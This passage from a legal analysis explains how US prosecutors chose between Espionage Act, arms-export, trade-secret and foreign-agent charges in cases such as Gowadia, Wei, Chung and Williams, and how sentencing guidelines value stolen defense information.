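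The sentencing of Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer convicted of economic espionage, suggested that the law might reach unclassified company documents. The trial judge sentenced him under the guideline for gathering national defense information, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the sentence in 2011. Chung's lawyer, John Cline, asked for a rehearing, arguing that none of the material was classified or closely held by the government. He warned that the same reading could extend to section 793 itself, and said that virtually every prosecution under that section in sixty years had involved classified information. The court denied the petition that December.

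Cline's warning is worth taking seriously because the guideline and the statute use nearly the same words. But the ruling was about sentencing, so the crime itself still requires close government control of the information. A contractor's unclassified drawing is most likely to meet that requirement if the Pentagon has restricted who may see it. If only the company protects it, the trade-secret and export laws are a safer basis for charges.

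### Noshir Gowadia's twenty-one counts

Noshir Gowadia worked for almost twenty years at Northrop, where he was a lead engineer on the system that hides the heat of the B-2 stealth bomber's exhaust, and then started a consulting business. According to *United States v. Gowadia* (McKeown, 2014), he made six trips to China between 2003 and 2005. The Chinese government covered his expenses and paid him more than $100,000. He designed an exhaust nozzle to make a Chinese cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to find, and analyzed how the missile would fare against an American AIM-9. He also wrote to a Swiss defense official and to businesspeople in Israel and Germany, offering similar technology for their aircraft and disclosing classified details of American systems.

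The final indictment had 21 counts, and prosecutors later dropped four. *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2015) sets out the other 17.

| Conduct | Espionage Act counts | Arms Export Control Act (AECA) counts | Other counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping China with its cruise missile | 6, 7 and 8 (section 794) | 1 (conspiracy) and 2 | | Guilty, except on 7 |
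| Giving a presentation on advanced exhaust systems | 3 and 4 (section 793) | | | Not guilty |
| Faxing a proposal to the Swiss official | 9 (section 793) | 12 | | Guilty |
| Emailing proposals to Israel and Germany | 10 and 11 (section 793) | 13 and 14 | | Guilty |
| Keeping defense information | 15 (section 793) | | | Guilty |
| Laundering the proceeds of count 2 | | | 19 | Guilty |
| Filing false tax returns | | | 20 and 21 | Guilty |

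After a 41-day trial and six days of deliberation, the jury returned its verdict on August 9, 2010. Of the fourteen convictions, six were for espionage offenses, five for arms-export offenses and three for money laundering or tax offenses. The fax to Switzerland led to two convictions, one for disclosing defense information to someone not entitled to it and one for exporting technical data without a license. The emails to Israel and Germany also led to convictions for both offenses.

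Classification alone does not easily explain the acquittals. Counts 7 and 8 both concerned files classified Secret that Gowadia had emailed to a Chinese agent, but the jury acquitted him on count 7 and convicted him on count 8. It also acquitted him on counts 3 and 4, which concerned Secret material too. The jurors gave no reasons and may have doubted some other element, but they evidently did not treat the classification level as decisive.

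Before the trial, Judge Gillmor had ruled that Gowadia could not challenge the government's decision to classify information, though he could still argue that the information did not relate to the national defense. The two arguments overlap in practice, because the same evidence can support both. Gowadia testified that his work for China drew on published literature and student projects, that basic physics cannot be classified, and that he had made up figures for the B-2 to market himself. But McKeown noted that agents had seized a document from which he had cut the word "secret", and that he had written that his activities amounted to "espionage and treason".

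Gowadia challenged Gillmor's ruling on appeal but withdrew the argument, so the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the ruling was correct. His other complaint about the trial was that the jury instructions had relieved the government of its burden to prove that his information was not in the public domain, and had omitted its burden to prove that the technical data were not basic marketing information.

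McKeown rejected both points and upheld all the convictions. The instructions required prosecutors to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not in the public domain, and they excluded basic marketing information from the definition of technical data. She thought they were arguably clearer than those the court had approved in the case of Chi Mak, the naval engineer. Her ruling concerned only the arms-export charges, counts 2, 12, 13 and 14. It did not change what prosecutors have to prove about public information under the Espionage Act.

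### Jinchao Wei and the ship manuals

Gowadia had disclosed information classified as high as Top Secret. Prosecutors brought the same charge against Jinchao Wei, a machinist's mate on the amphibious assault ship USS Essex, over much less sensitive material. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer contacted him through social media, at first posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. Over the next 18 months Wei sold him photographs, ship locations, descriptions of the Essex's defensive weapons and about 60 technical and operating manuals for more than $12,000.

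The manuals that Wei shared were probably unclassified but controlled, like the arms-export data that Chi Mak tried to send to China. *U.S. Navy Sailor Arrested and Charged with Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, 2023) describes manuals with export-control warnings, some of which the Navy had labeled "critical technology". The same office's sentencing announcement, *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*, adds that Wei took his documents from restricted Navy computer systems. Neither announcement calls the manuals classified, although the Star-Telegram reported that Wei had shared thousands of pages of classified documents. After his arrest, Wei told agents that he had been "sharing the unclassified document", then corrected himself to say only "document".

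Prosecutors charged Wei with espionage and conspiracy under section 794, and with three illegal exports and an export conspiracy under the AECA. The manuals were important to both sets of charges. The indictment cited his sending a weapons-control manual in October 2022 as an export violation. It also listed the manuals, along with the photographs and ship locations, among the things he gave the intelligence officer.

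At the trial in August 2025, defense lawyer Sean Jones compared many of the documents to a car owner's manual and said much of the material was available online, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). Prosecutor Adam Barry denied that it was public and said an enemy could use it to target or sabotage ships. Under *Heine* and *Squillacote*, the defense needed to show that the Navy had released the information or never guarded it, which was difficult because of the restricted computer systems.

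The lawyers also argued about Wei's state of mind. Jones said that Wei thought his contact was an academic and considered their conversations educational. But Wei had told a fellow sailor early on that an offer of $500 to report which ships were in port was "quite obviously" espionage. Jones replied that Wei had refused that request and had then received assurances about the later ones. Both sides agreed that Wei had no political motive, but this did not help him much because section 794 requires only reason to believe that the information would help a foreign nation.

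The jury convicted him on all six espionage and export counts and acquitted him of naturalization fraud. In January 2026 the judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison. The verdict shows that prosecutors can win a section 794 case built largely on material they do not describe as classified. It does not establish that the manuals alone were national defense information, because jurors could have based the espionage convictions on the ship locations or the descriptions of weapons. A jury's verdict also does not bind other courts.

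Before Wei's arrest, prosecutors across the country had brought charges under section 794 only five times in six years. The Justice Department announced his case together with that of another sailor, Wenheng Zhao. Prosecutors charged Zhao with conspiracy and bribery instead, and he pleaded guilty.

### Trying a case about secrets

Before 1980, a defendant who knew secrets could tell prosecutors that he would have to reveal them to defend himself, a tactic lawyers call graymail. Prosecutors could not be sure before the trial whether the judge would allow this, so they sometimes dropped cases to be safe. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 to make judges decide such questions in advance. The senator who introduced the bill promised that a defendant would no longer be able to threaten the government by saying he would reveal secrets that later proved inadmissible,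 according to *Nauta supplemental briefing on ordinary meaning and scope of CIPA Section 3* (2023), a brief for one of Trump's codefendants in the Mar-a-Lago case.

The procedure has seven main steps:

1. **Conference.** Either side can ask the judge for a meeting to set a timetable. In the Mar-a-Lago case, the U.S. government's *Government's Motion for a Pretrial Conference* (2023) also asked for a security officer to help the court handle classified records.
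2. **Protective order.** If prosecutors ask, the judge must issue an order against disclosing the classified information they give the defense. The U.S. government's *Government supplemental motion to modify protective orders re classified information* (2023) argued that such an order can let defense lawyers read material that their clients may not see. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order granting government CIPA Section 4 motions* (2024), the judge barred two of Trump's codefendants from personally reviewing the classified evidence.
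3. **Discovery.** Prosecutors can ask the judge for permission to delete classified details from what they hand over, or to replace them with a summary. In a 2025 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked whether the defense would normally be entitled to the information, whether the government had a plausible claim to secrecy, and whether the information would at least help the defense. The government has to prove only the second point.
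4. **Notice.** The defendant must tell prosecutors before trial which classified information he expects to reveal. If he does not, the judge can exclude it.
5. **Hearing.** The judge decides, usually behind closed doors, whether each item is relevant and admissible.
6. **Substitution.** For an admissible item, prosecutors can offer a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make his defense.
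7. **Objection.** If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the indictment, unless a lesser remedy would be fair, such as dismissing particular counts or ruling against the government on the point in dispute. Prosecutors can appeal before the trial begins.

CIPA therefore stops a defendant from making empty threats to reveal secrets, but it does not protect a secret that he needs for his defense. If such a secret has no adequate substitute, the government must disclose it or accept the damage to its case. In the AIPAC case, Judge Ellis ruled that the lobbyists could use classified information at trial, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the ruling in February 2009. That May, prosecutors dropped the charges, citing the states of mind they would have to prove and the classified information a trial would reveal.

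An espionage charge makes this problem worse because jurors have to decide whether the seeker drawing relates to the national defense, which is an element of the crime. As in a trade-secret trial, a witness has to explain the drawing and face cross-examination, but in an espionage case the Pentagon must be willing to allow that testimony. The judge can keep parts of an exhibit from the public, but the defendant has a right to confront the evidence against him, and jurors need to see enough of it to reach a verdict.

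Charging a different crime reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the trade-secret prosecution of Hanjuan Jin, the Motorola engineer, the government found that some discovery documents were partly classified and asked the judge to examine them in private. Courthouse News reported that he accepted the government's claim of secrecy, relying largely on a sworn statement from a senior FBI official.

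## Why prosecutors chose the charges they did

In six of the cases already described, the type of information stolen only partly explains the charges. If it settled the matter, prosecutors would charge espionage for defense secrets, an arms-export offense for controlled data, and trade-secret theft for everything else. The table lists the charges that ended in a verdict or a guilty plea, and the main alternatives that did not.

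| Defendant | Status of the material | Charges | Charges left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mak | Unclassified naval data under export control | Arms-export conspiracy and attempts; acting as a foreign agent; false statement | Both EEA offenses; Espionage Act |
| Chung | Boeing trade secrets, unclassified according to his lawyer | Economic espionage and conspiracy; acting as a foreign agent; false statement; obstruction | Theft of trade secrets; arms export; Espionage Act |
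| Gowadia | Defense information classified as high as Top Secret, some of it also technical data | Espionage Act; arms export; money laundering; false tax returns | Both EEA offenses; acting as a foreign agent |
| Gong | Trade secrets, with many files marked "EXPORT CONTROLLED" | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage; arms export; Espionage Act; acting as a foreign agent |
| Williams | Trade secrets, unclassified according to his employer | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage; export violations; Espionage Act; acting as a foreign agent |
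| Wei | Navy manuals with export-control warnings, photographs and ship locations | Espionage Act; arms export; naturalization fraud | Both EEA offenses; acting as a foreign agent |

The status of the material limits which charges prosecutors can choose. Gowadia, the only one of the six defendants known for certain to have disclosed classified information, faced espionage charges, and nobody faced them over a purely commercial secret. But Mak, Gong and Wei all took export-restricted military documents, and the main charges were illegal export for Mak, trade-secret theft for Gong and espionage for Wei.

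Prosecutors seldom explain in public why they chose particular charges. The closest thing to an official explanation in these cases concerns Wei. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China* describes section 794 as "reserved for the most serious circumstances" in which someone passes on defense information to harm the United States or help a foreign power. This general policy does not explain why manuals that the department never called classified met the standard. For the other five, the reasons have to be inferred from the evidence prosecutors had and what each charge would have required them to prove.

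### What prosecutors could prove the defendant did

The Mak and Chung cases are the best to compare. Judge Carney tried both in Southern California, and the same assistant US attorney, Gregory Staples, represented the government in both appeals. Differences in local practice therefore cannot explain why prosecutors charged Mak with arms-export violations and Chung with economic espionage.

The evidence can explain why prosecutors charged Mak and Chung differently. Agents stopped Mak's relatives at an airport with his disk in their luggage, which was clear evidence of an attempted export. They found Chung's documents under his house. Keeping documents at home is not an export offense, but the Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to knowingly possess a stolen trade secret.

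Even against Mak, prosecutors had less success with an export that nobody had intercepted. The indictment in *United States v. Chi Mak*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, also accused him of exporting a third document in March 2004, a proposal for the electrical system of the DD(X), a planned Navy warship. The judge dismissed that count before instructing the jury, according to Smith, whose opinion gives no reason.

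Prosecutors could have also charged Mak with economic espionage, since they believed he was working from lists of information that China wanted. One likely reason they did not is that a State Department certification made the export charge easier to prove. Under the EEA, they would have had to persuade the jury without such a certification that the same documents were trade secrets.

Gowadia had left records of what he sent. Customs officers inspected a container he had shipped from Singapore to Honolulu, and the FBI found an 18-inch stack of papers in it, some about the B-2 bomber. Agents later copied his laptop and obtained emails in which he offered his services abroad (*Gowadia v. United States*, U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2015). Prosecutors could therefore base charges on particular faxes, emails and presentations, and add a separate count for the defense information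 he had kept.

Gong's case resembles Chung's in this respect. According to FBI agent Igor Neyman's affidavit in *United States v. Chenguang Gong* (2024), Gong copied files on 16 days, and agents found some of them on his devices. But they never found two of the three drives he had used. The missing drives might have been taken abroad or thrown away. Local News Matters pointed out that the government had not charged him with selling the secrets or giving them to China. Without proof that he had transferred the files or tried to, prosecutors could not support an arms-export charge.

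Williams's case is an exception to this pattern. Prosecutors could prove the transfers because they had his contracts with the buyer and records of the payments, but they charged him only with theft of trade secrets.

### Old evidence and time limits

Prosecutors normally have five years from a crime to indict, including for both EEA offenses, AECA violations, acting as a foreign agent and false statements. For espionage they have ten years, or no limit if the offense is capital. They also cannot use the EEA against anything done before it became law in 1996, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a law that did not exist when they acted.

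These rules kept prosecutors from charging Chung with the conduct they could document best. In 1985 he sent Chinese officials material on the B-1 bomber with the help of an official at the consulate in San Francisco. In letters that year, Graber recounts, he acknowledged that information about the space shuttle was "classified as secret" and that the Defense Department controlled data on a helicopter's structure. Those letters would have been strong evidence in an arms-export trial that he knew he was breaking the law. But the time for an export charge had run out in 1990, long before anyone found them.

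The longer statute of limitations for espionage would have helped prosecutors only a little. Chung was indicted in February 2008, so a ten-year limit would have reached back to February 1998, covering his 2001 talks in China but not the bomber manuals. Prosecutors might have argued that delivering the manuals was a capital offense with no time limit, but they would then have had to prove exactly what he had sent 23 years earlier and that it was a defense secret at the time.

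Charging possession avoided all this, and prosecutors could still use the letters from the 1980s as evidence of his intent. Dates did more to determine the charge in this case than in any of the others. Graber's opinion supports that conclusion because it divides the evidence at the start of the five-year period.

Prosecutors could have tried the same approach with Gong. According to the Justice Department, agents in May 2023 found hundreds of documents marked confidential or proprietary that belonged to a Texas technology company where he had worked until 2014. It was too late to charge him with copying them, but he still had them. Prosecutors charged only the 2023 theft, perhaps because the evidence was fresh and the company that owned those files could say exactly what they were worth.

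### Whether a foreign government could be shown

Wei was the easiest of the six to connect to a foreign government. Prosecutors had photographs and identification documents showing that his contact was a Chinese intelligence officer, and they had the handwritten receipts Wei sent him to get paid. This probably explains much of the difference between the charges against Wei and those against Gong.

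Gong had once wanted to help China's military. In a 2019 email he wrote that he "took a risk" by traveling to China for its talent programs because he worked for an American military company. He thought he could "do something" for China's advanced military chips, the Justice Department said. He kept seeking Chinese funding until at least March 2022, a year before the theft. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind judges in Los Angeles, had accepted a much longer gap in Chung's case, so a charge of economic espionage might have succeeded. But Gong's proposals concerned technology other than what he stole, mainly signal converters and night-vision sensors, and he copied about half of the files after accepting a job with an American competitor.

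Prosecutors left China out of the charge and raised it at sentencing. Courthouse News noted that the single count covered only the theft in spring 2023, although prosecutors described conduct going back a decade. This was a sensible way to use troubling evidence that might not have convinced a jury.

The requirement that a senior official approve economic espionage charges probably did not determine which charges prosecutors chose. Lawyers from the National Security Division, whose head can give that approval, worked on both the Gong and Williams prosecutions.

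### Acting as a foreign agent

Section 951 of Title 18 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. Diplomats and consular officers are exempt. An agent is someone who agrees to operate in the country under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. The maximum prison term is ten years.

To convict a foreign agent under section 951, prosecutors do not have to prove that the information he gathered was secret or valuable, or that he gathered any at all. This made the charge useful against Mak, whose main defense was that his documents were public. Had the jury agreed, it would have had to acquit him of the attempted exports, but it could still have convicted him of working for China. The section 951 count in the Central District of California indictment is a single sentence that does not mention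 a document.

The same indictment charged Mak's wife, brother, sister-in-law and nephew with conspiracy and with violating section 951, but the attempted-export counts named only Mak. Section 951 gave prosecutors a second charge against relatives who had allegedly helped to copy, encrypt or carry the files and might plausibly have claimed not to know what was in them.

Direction or control is harder to prove than intent. An engineer who decides on her own to help a foreign navy can commit economic espionage, but she is not that navy's agent. Graber upheld Chung's conviction on the agent charge by reading the 1987 letter from Gu Weihao, the Chinese aviation official, as handing Chung over to Mak, his new handler. She also thought a judge could find that Chung did the "tedious task" of indexing hundreds of specifications in 2003 because someone in China wanted him to. That inference is weak,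 since no witness or document identified anyone who had asked for the index.

The charge would have been weak against the two men who faced only trade-secret counts. Gong applied to Chinese programs, but an applicant is not yet under their direction, and Williams had contracts with a private broker. The charge would have suited Gowadia and Wei, who did work that Chinese officials had asked for, but prosecutors probably saw little reason to add a ten-year offense to one that carries life in prison.

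### False statements as a fallback

Lying to federal agents is a separate crime under section 1001 of Title 18, with a maximum of five years in prison. The statement must be knowingly false and material, meaning it could have influenced the investigation. Prosecutors charged both Mak and Chung with this crime, which can still lead to a conviction if the main charges fail.

A false-statement charge is a better fallback when prosecutors can prove the lie without proving the rest of the case. Mak told agents that he had given the documents to his brother to help him pick out engineering books for Mak in Hong Kong. The indictment alleged that this was false because Mak had meant the documents for the Chinese government. Jurors who doubted that would probably have doubted the rest of the case too. The charge against Mak's nephew was a better fallback because the nephew had denied helping to encrypt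 the disk, and prosecutors could disprove that without showing where the disk was going or what was on it.

Chung said that his supervisor, William Novak, had made an exception to Boeing's rules and let him take the documents home. Novak testified only that he did not recall such a request. Judge Graber agreed that this did not directly contradict Chung, but she upheld the conviction because Boeing did not let engineers take documents home permanently and had disposed of old ones carefully. The conviction could have stood even if none of the six documents had contained a trade secret.

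Gong denied having the two missing drives or knowing where they were, according to Neyman. To charge him with lying, prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew the location of drives they could not find.

### Secrecy and plea bargains

Prosecutors' fear of exposing secrets at trial can affect charges, as it did when they dropped the AIPAC case. But they still tried Gowadia over Top Secret information. The government is more likely to risk exposing secrets if the defendant has already given them to a foreign power and no lesser charge would reflect the seriousness of what he did.

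A guilty plea to almost any charge avoids most of the risk of exposing secrets at trial, so prosecutors have a reason to bargain. Defendants bargain to reduce their prison time. The case of James Hitselberger, a former Navy linguist, shows how much charges can be reduced. Prosecutors indicted him on two felony counts under the Espionage Act after several classified documents were found in his possession, and later added four more felony counts. He eventually pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, removing classified documents without authorization, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Espionage Act Case Was "Overcharged," Defense Says*. Both sides then asked the judge to limit any jail term to the time he had already served.

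The final charge may therefore not reflect what prosecutors first thought a defendant had done. But a plea bargain cannot explain why they chose trade-secret theft in Gong's case, because that was already the only charge when the FBI arrested him in February 2024, 17 months before he pleaded guilty.

### Why Williams faced only trade-secret charges

The charges against Williams are the hardest of the six to explain. Both counts were for ordinary theft of trade secrets, even though he sold software meant only for the United States and its allies to a broker that openly served the Russian government, and prosecutors had proof of the sales. The Justice Department quoted Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, calling his conduct "a crime of national security".

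An Espionage Act charge would have been difficult. Trenchant said the tools were not classified, according to *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*. Williams's lawyer went further and told the judge that they were "commercial products" the company could sell to any customer without government permission, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The lawyer's claim does not necessarily contradict the Justice Department's account, because a company can choose to sell only to allies even if no law requires it. But it would have made it hard to prove that the government, and not just Trenchant, was guarding the information.

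The lawyer's claim is less convincing as an answer to an export charge, since sending technology to Russia can require a license even if sending it to Britain does not. Geography was a bigger complication. Williams made his first sale in April 2022 and moved to the United States only in July 2023. He copied code from Trenchant's networks in both Washington and Sydney, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. Prosecutors would have had to establish which country each component left and which rules covered it. Public accounts do not show whether they considered this.

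Economic espionage was the most realistic alternative charge. Williams's lawyer said prosecutors had no evidence that he "knew or intended" that the broker would resell the tools to the Russian government or any other. If prosecutors had believed Williams knew, the lawyer argued, they would have brought "different, more serious, charges". This is the most direct explanation of the charging decision in the record, but it comes from a lawyer who was asking for a shorter sentence.

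Prosecutors had a reasonable answer to it. Section 1831 requires only knowledge that a foreign government will benefit, and the broker advertised that it supplied the Russian government. Williams seems to have kept up with its advertising. In September 2023 the broker publicly raised the prices it would pay for some exploits, and by that December he had a contract for $2 million, a price described in a court document as consistent with the public offer. He also learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold, so he knew that his buyer might be reselling it, and he then sold at least one more tool. But his buyer had commercial customers too, and the Treasury Department said only that it had resold some of the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", without naming Russia. Jurors could have concluded that he did not care who used the tools without concluding that he knew a foreign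 government would benefit.

The timing of his plea may also help explain the charges. He confessed when FBI agents confronted him with the contracts and payment records on August 6, 2025. His lawyers negotiated with prosecutors over the next two months, and he signed a plea agreement on October 10, before the public knew of any charge. There is no earlier indictment to show whether prosecutors gave up a more serious charge.

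Both sides gained from settling early. Prosecutors avoided a trial at which witnesses would have had to explain working exploits. Even at the sentencing, the judge closed part of the hearing so that the company and the government could discuss the damage, and Williams's lawyer complained that he had received a summary of the losses only the day before. Prosecutors also did not need a heavier charge to get the sentence they wanted. They asked for nine years, which a single count would have allowed. The judge took the harm to national security into account, as she could have under either charge.

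The government sanctioned the Russian broker separately, on the day of the sentencing, in the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The Act applies to people who knowingly take part in or benefit from a major theft of trade secrets that threatens national security, and the government does not have to convince a jury to impose sanctions.

The best explanation for the charge is that the theft was provable, there was some doubt about what Williams knew, and he confessed early. The theft and the confession are on the record, but how much the doubt mattered to prosecutors is a guess.

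### Choosing the charges in order

A prosecutor with a new case can work through the same considerations in five steps.

1. **Status of the material.** Was the government guarding it, was it on an export-control list, and did the owner keep it secret for a commercial reason? Each "no" removes a charge.
2. **Provable act.** If there is evidence of a transfer abroad or an attempt, an export charge is possible. If the evidence shows only copying or possession, the choice is usually between the EEA and, for defense secrets, section 793. Acts outside the time limit can serve only as evidence.
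3. **Foreign link.** Evidence that the defendant knew a foreign government would benefit supports economic espionage, and for defense secrets delivered abroad, section 794. Evidence that officials directed the defendant supports section 951.
4. **Secrecy cost.** What would witnesses have to reveal to prove each remaining charge, and will the company and the relevant agency allow it?
5. **Expected sentence.** If a simpler charge allows the sentence that prosecutors would realistically seek, a harder one adds risk for little benefit. If it does not, the harder charge may be worth a trial.

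Suppose a test engineer at a company that makes sonar for torpedoes accepts a job at a foreign state university's laboratory. Before leaving, he copies 900 unclassified files to a portable drive. He emails one of them, a procedure for calibrating the sonar, to the laboratory's director. FBI agents find the drive in his apartment. He says his manager let him take the files, but she says she refused.

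An Espionage Act charge is a poor choice because the files are unclassified and the Navy has not restricted access to them. The export and trade-secret laws both apply to the calibration procedure, which is technical data for a military item and which the company has kept secret from competitors. The email is an export, but prosecutors can prove only copying and possession for the other 899 files. They would pick the few of those that are most clearly trade secrets and charge theft under section 1832.

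When the engineer sent the email, he knew that the director worked for a state university, which could count as a foreign instrumentality. That supports one count of economic espionage. Section 951 does not fit, because nobody told the engineer what to bring. A trial would carry a moderate risk of exposing the secret, because an engineer from the company would have to explain the procedure to the jury, but the judge could keep the details from the public.

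Prosecutors would probably indict him for the export, several thefts of trade secrets and the false statement about his manager, and ask Washington to approve the economic espionage count. That count would be the natural one to drop in plea negotiations, because it is the hardest to prove and its maximum sentence is five years shorter than that of the export charge. If he had never sent the email, there would be no export charge, the job offer would be the only foreign link, and the case would be much like the one against Gong.

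## How the sentences were calculated and what they came to

Federal judges begin sentencing by calculating a range in months under the Sentencing Guidelines. Every crime has a starting offense level. The judge adds levels for facts that make the crime worse, subtracts levels for facts in the defendant's favor, and looks up the range in a table using the total and the defendant's criminal record. People who steal from defense contractors usually have no record, so the ranges below are for first offenders. Adding six levels roughly doubles the range. The judge must calculate the range correctly but may then impose a sentence above or below it.

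The starting levels come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024). The last column shows the sentencing range each level would produce if no other factors applied.

| Offense | Guideline | Starting level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets; economic espionage | 2B1.1 | 6, plus levels for the loss | 0–6 before any loss |
| Export in breach of the EAR | 2M5.1 | 26 if the exporter evaded national security controls; usually 14 if not | 63–78; 15–21 |
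| Unlicensed arms export under the AECA | 2M5.2 | 26, or 14 for a few small arms | 63–78; 15–21 |
| Willfully passing on or keeping defense information | 2M3.3 | 24, or 29 if Top Secret | 51–63; 87–108 |
| Gathering defense information to help a foreign nation | 2M3.2 | 30, or 35 if Top Secret | 97–121; 168–210 |
| Delivering defense information to a foreign government | 2M3.1 | 37, or 42 if Top Secret | 210–262; 360 to life |

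For both offenses under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA), the owner's loss matters most, since it can raise the offense level by as much as 30. The judge adds two levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States, or four if the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. If the secret was going abroad anyway, the benefit to a foreign government therefore raises the offense level by only two more, even though it makes the crime economic espionage.

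Money does not affect the starting level for arms exports or espionage. An engineer who emails a missile drawing abroad starts at level 26 even if no competitor would pay for it. For espionage, the information's sensitivity matters only if it was Top Secret, so unclassified defense information starts at the same level as Secret information. This helps explain the sentence of Jinchao Wei, the sailor who sold ship manuals that prosecutors never called classified. Level 37 gives a range of 210 to 262 months, and he received 200, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years*.

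The starting level for dual-use technology depends on why the Commerce Department controls it. Yi-Chi Shih, the engineer who exported microwave chips, argued that the controls on them were a matter of foreign policy because the government had imposed them only to honor an international agreement on arms exports. Hurwitz rejected this in a second opinion in 2024 because the department's control list included national security as one of the reasons for controlling the chips. He also rejected the argument that level 26 should apply only to conduct as grave as spreading nuclear weapons. So a prosecutor can usually find the starting level by looking up the item on the list.

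### What an owner loses when it still has the secret

A copied drawing is harder to value than a stolen truck, because the owner still has the original and the FBI may recover the copy before any competitor sees it. Lawyers have used three main methods to estimate the loss.

Actual loss is the financial harm the theft caused, such as a lost contract. Intended loss is the harm the thief meant to cause, even if it never happened. The judge uses whichever is greater. Because these figures are often hard to establish for a trade secret, the Guidelines also let a judge consider what the owner spent developing it.

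Suppose a company spent $12 million developing the missile seeker, and the FBI finds the engineer's copy of the design in her desk. If the judge finds no actual or intended loss, her offense level stays at 6 and the sentencing range is zero to six months. If the judge counts the development cost as loss, the range starts at more than four years.

Xiaoqing Zheng, who took turbine designs from General Electric (GE), objected to counting intended loss. At the time of his sentencing, the rule about intended loss appeared only in the Sentencing Commission's commentary. Zheng argued that a recent Supreme Court decision had made the commentary less binding, and that the ordinary meaning of "loss" was actual loss, which in his case was zero. Nardini held that judges still had to follow the commentary.

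Other courts had disagreed about whether "loss" includes intended loss, but the Sentencing Commission largely ended the dispute in November 2024 by moving the definition into the text of the guideline. The Ninth Circuit (2025) readily interpreted "loss" to include intended loss in Kirilyuk's case, and noted that the Commission's fraud rules had mentioned intended loss since 1987.

The loss was harder to determine in Zheng's case. The probation office, which prepares a report for the judge, valued the secrets at between $1.5 million and $3.5 million, including the research costs that Zheng and his nephew had avoided. The judge instead used the profits GE would have lost if the conspiracy had succeeded, which she put at $1,058,800. That figure added 14 levels to the starting offense level of 6. She added two levels for sophisticated methods and conduct abroad, and four for the intended benefit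 to a foreign government. The total of 26 gave a sentencing range of 63 to 78 months, and she sentenced him to 24 months.

Winning the appeal might not have helped him much. With no loss counted, the remaining additions would still have brought him to offense level 16, because the addition for sophisticated methods sets a minimum level of 12. The range would have been 21 to 27 months, which includes the sentence he received.

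The trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used a similar method for Shan Shi, whose company had obtained its competitor Trelleborg's documents on buoyancy modules. Prosecutors pointed to Shi's written plans to take market share from Trelleborg and others. The judge noted that the sentencing range would be zero to six months with no loss and 41 to 51 months with a $3 million loss. The judge accepted the market-share method but set the loss at $1,050,000 and sentenced Shi to 16 months.

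Lost profits are the better measure when the thief has a business plan, because they at least concern harm to the owner. Development cost is closer to what the thief or a foreign government saved. The thief's incompetence also does not lower it, which may be one reason prosecutors like it.

### Pricing seven aircraft manuals

Su Bin worked with two Chinese military officers who hacked into American defense companies. He told them which files to take, translated stolen material and assessed its value. The data concerned the C-17 military transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters, among other projects. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack computers and illegally export military data, which carried at most five years in prison.

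One of the officers claimed they had taken 85,000 files about the C-17. For the loss calculation, prosecutors valued only seven, all technical manuals. Colonel Amanda Myers, who managed the C-17 program, estimated the engineering hours needed to produce a page, with different estimates for text and illustrations, and multiplied them by $200 an hour. According to the Justice Department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), her figure was $1,875,020, based on the manuals' 2016 page counts.

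But the theft had taken place years earlier, and nobody knew how many of the pages had been illustrations at the time. Myers assumed that all of them were text, the cheapest possibility, and reached $1,527,200. This was $27,200 above the threshold for adding 16 levels.

Su's expert, Timothy Sestak, put the cost at $742,177.50, which would have added 14 levels. He argued that most of the difficult work came earlier in the aircraft's life and that manufacturers reuse material from one plane's manuals in another's. Prosecutors replied that he had neither examined the manuals nor explained his calculations. They added that if the early work was harder, Myers's estimate was too low, because she had used the rates in a 2010 contract.

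Su also argued that he had never intended to cause a loss of that size. He relied on the Seventh Circuit's 2016 decision in Yihao Pu's case, which required evidence of the loss the thief intended. Prosecutors said that case was different because both sides had agreed there was no actual loss. They cited an Eighth Circuit case about an employee who took two copies of software that had cost $700,000 to develop. The court had accepted a loss of $1.4 million, counting the development cost once for each copy.

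That method is hard to defend as a measure of loss, since the second copy cost almost nothing to make. The figure for the seven manuals was also artificial, because the Air Force could still use them and they were a tiny part of what Su's group claimed to have stolen. It was probably too low as a measure of what China had gained.

Prosecutors also asked for the four-level increase for benefiting a foreign government, although Su had not been convicted of economic espionage. They argued that they had to show only that the benefit was more likely than not for thefts he had completed, and to establish it with reasonable certainty for thefts he had only planned. They calculated a range starting at 57 months and asked for 57 months. Su asked for 30 months, and the judge sentenced him to 46.

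### The 2026 loss table

In April 2026 the Commission voted to raise the dollar thresholds for the first time since 2015. Prices had risen, so a given sum represented less harm than before, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) set November 1 as the effective date. These are the steps that matter most for stolen technology:

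| Old threshold: loss of more than | New threshold: loss of more than | Levels added |
|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | $750,000 | 14 |
| $1.5 million | $2 million | 16 |
| $3.5 million | $5 million | 18 |
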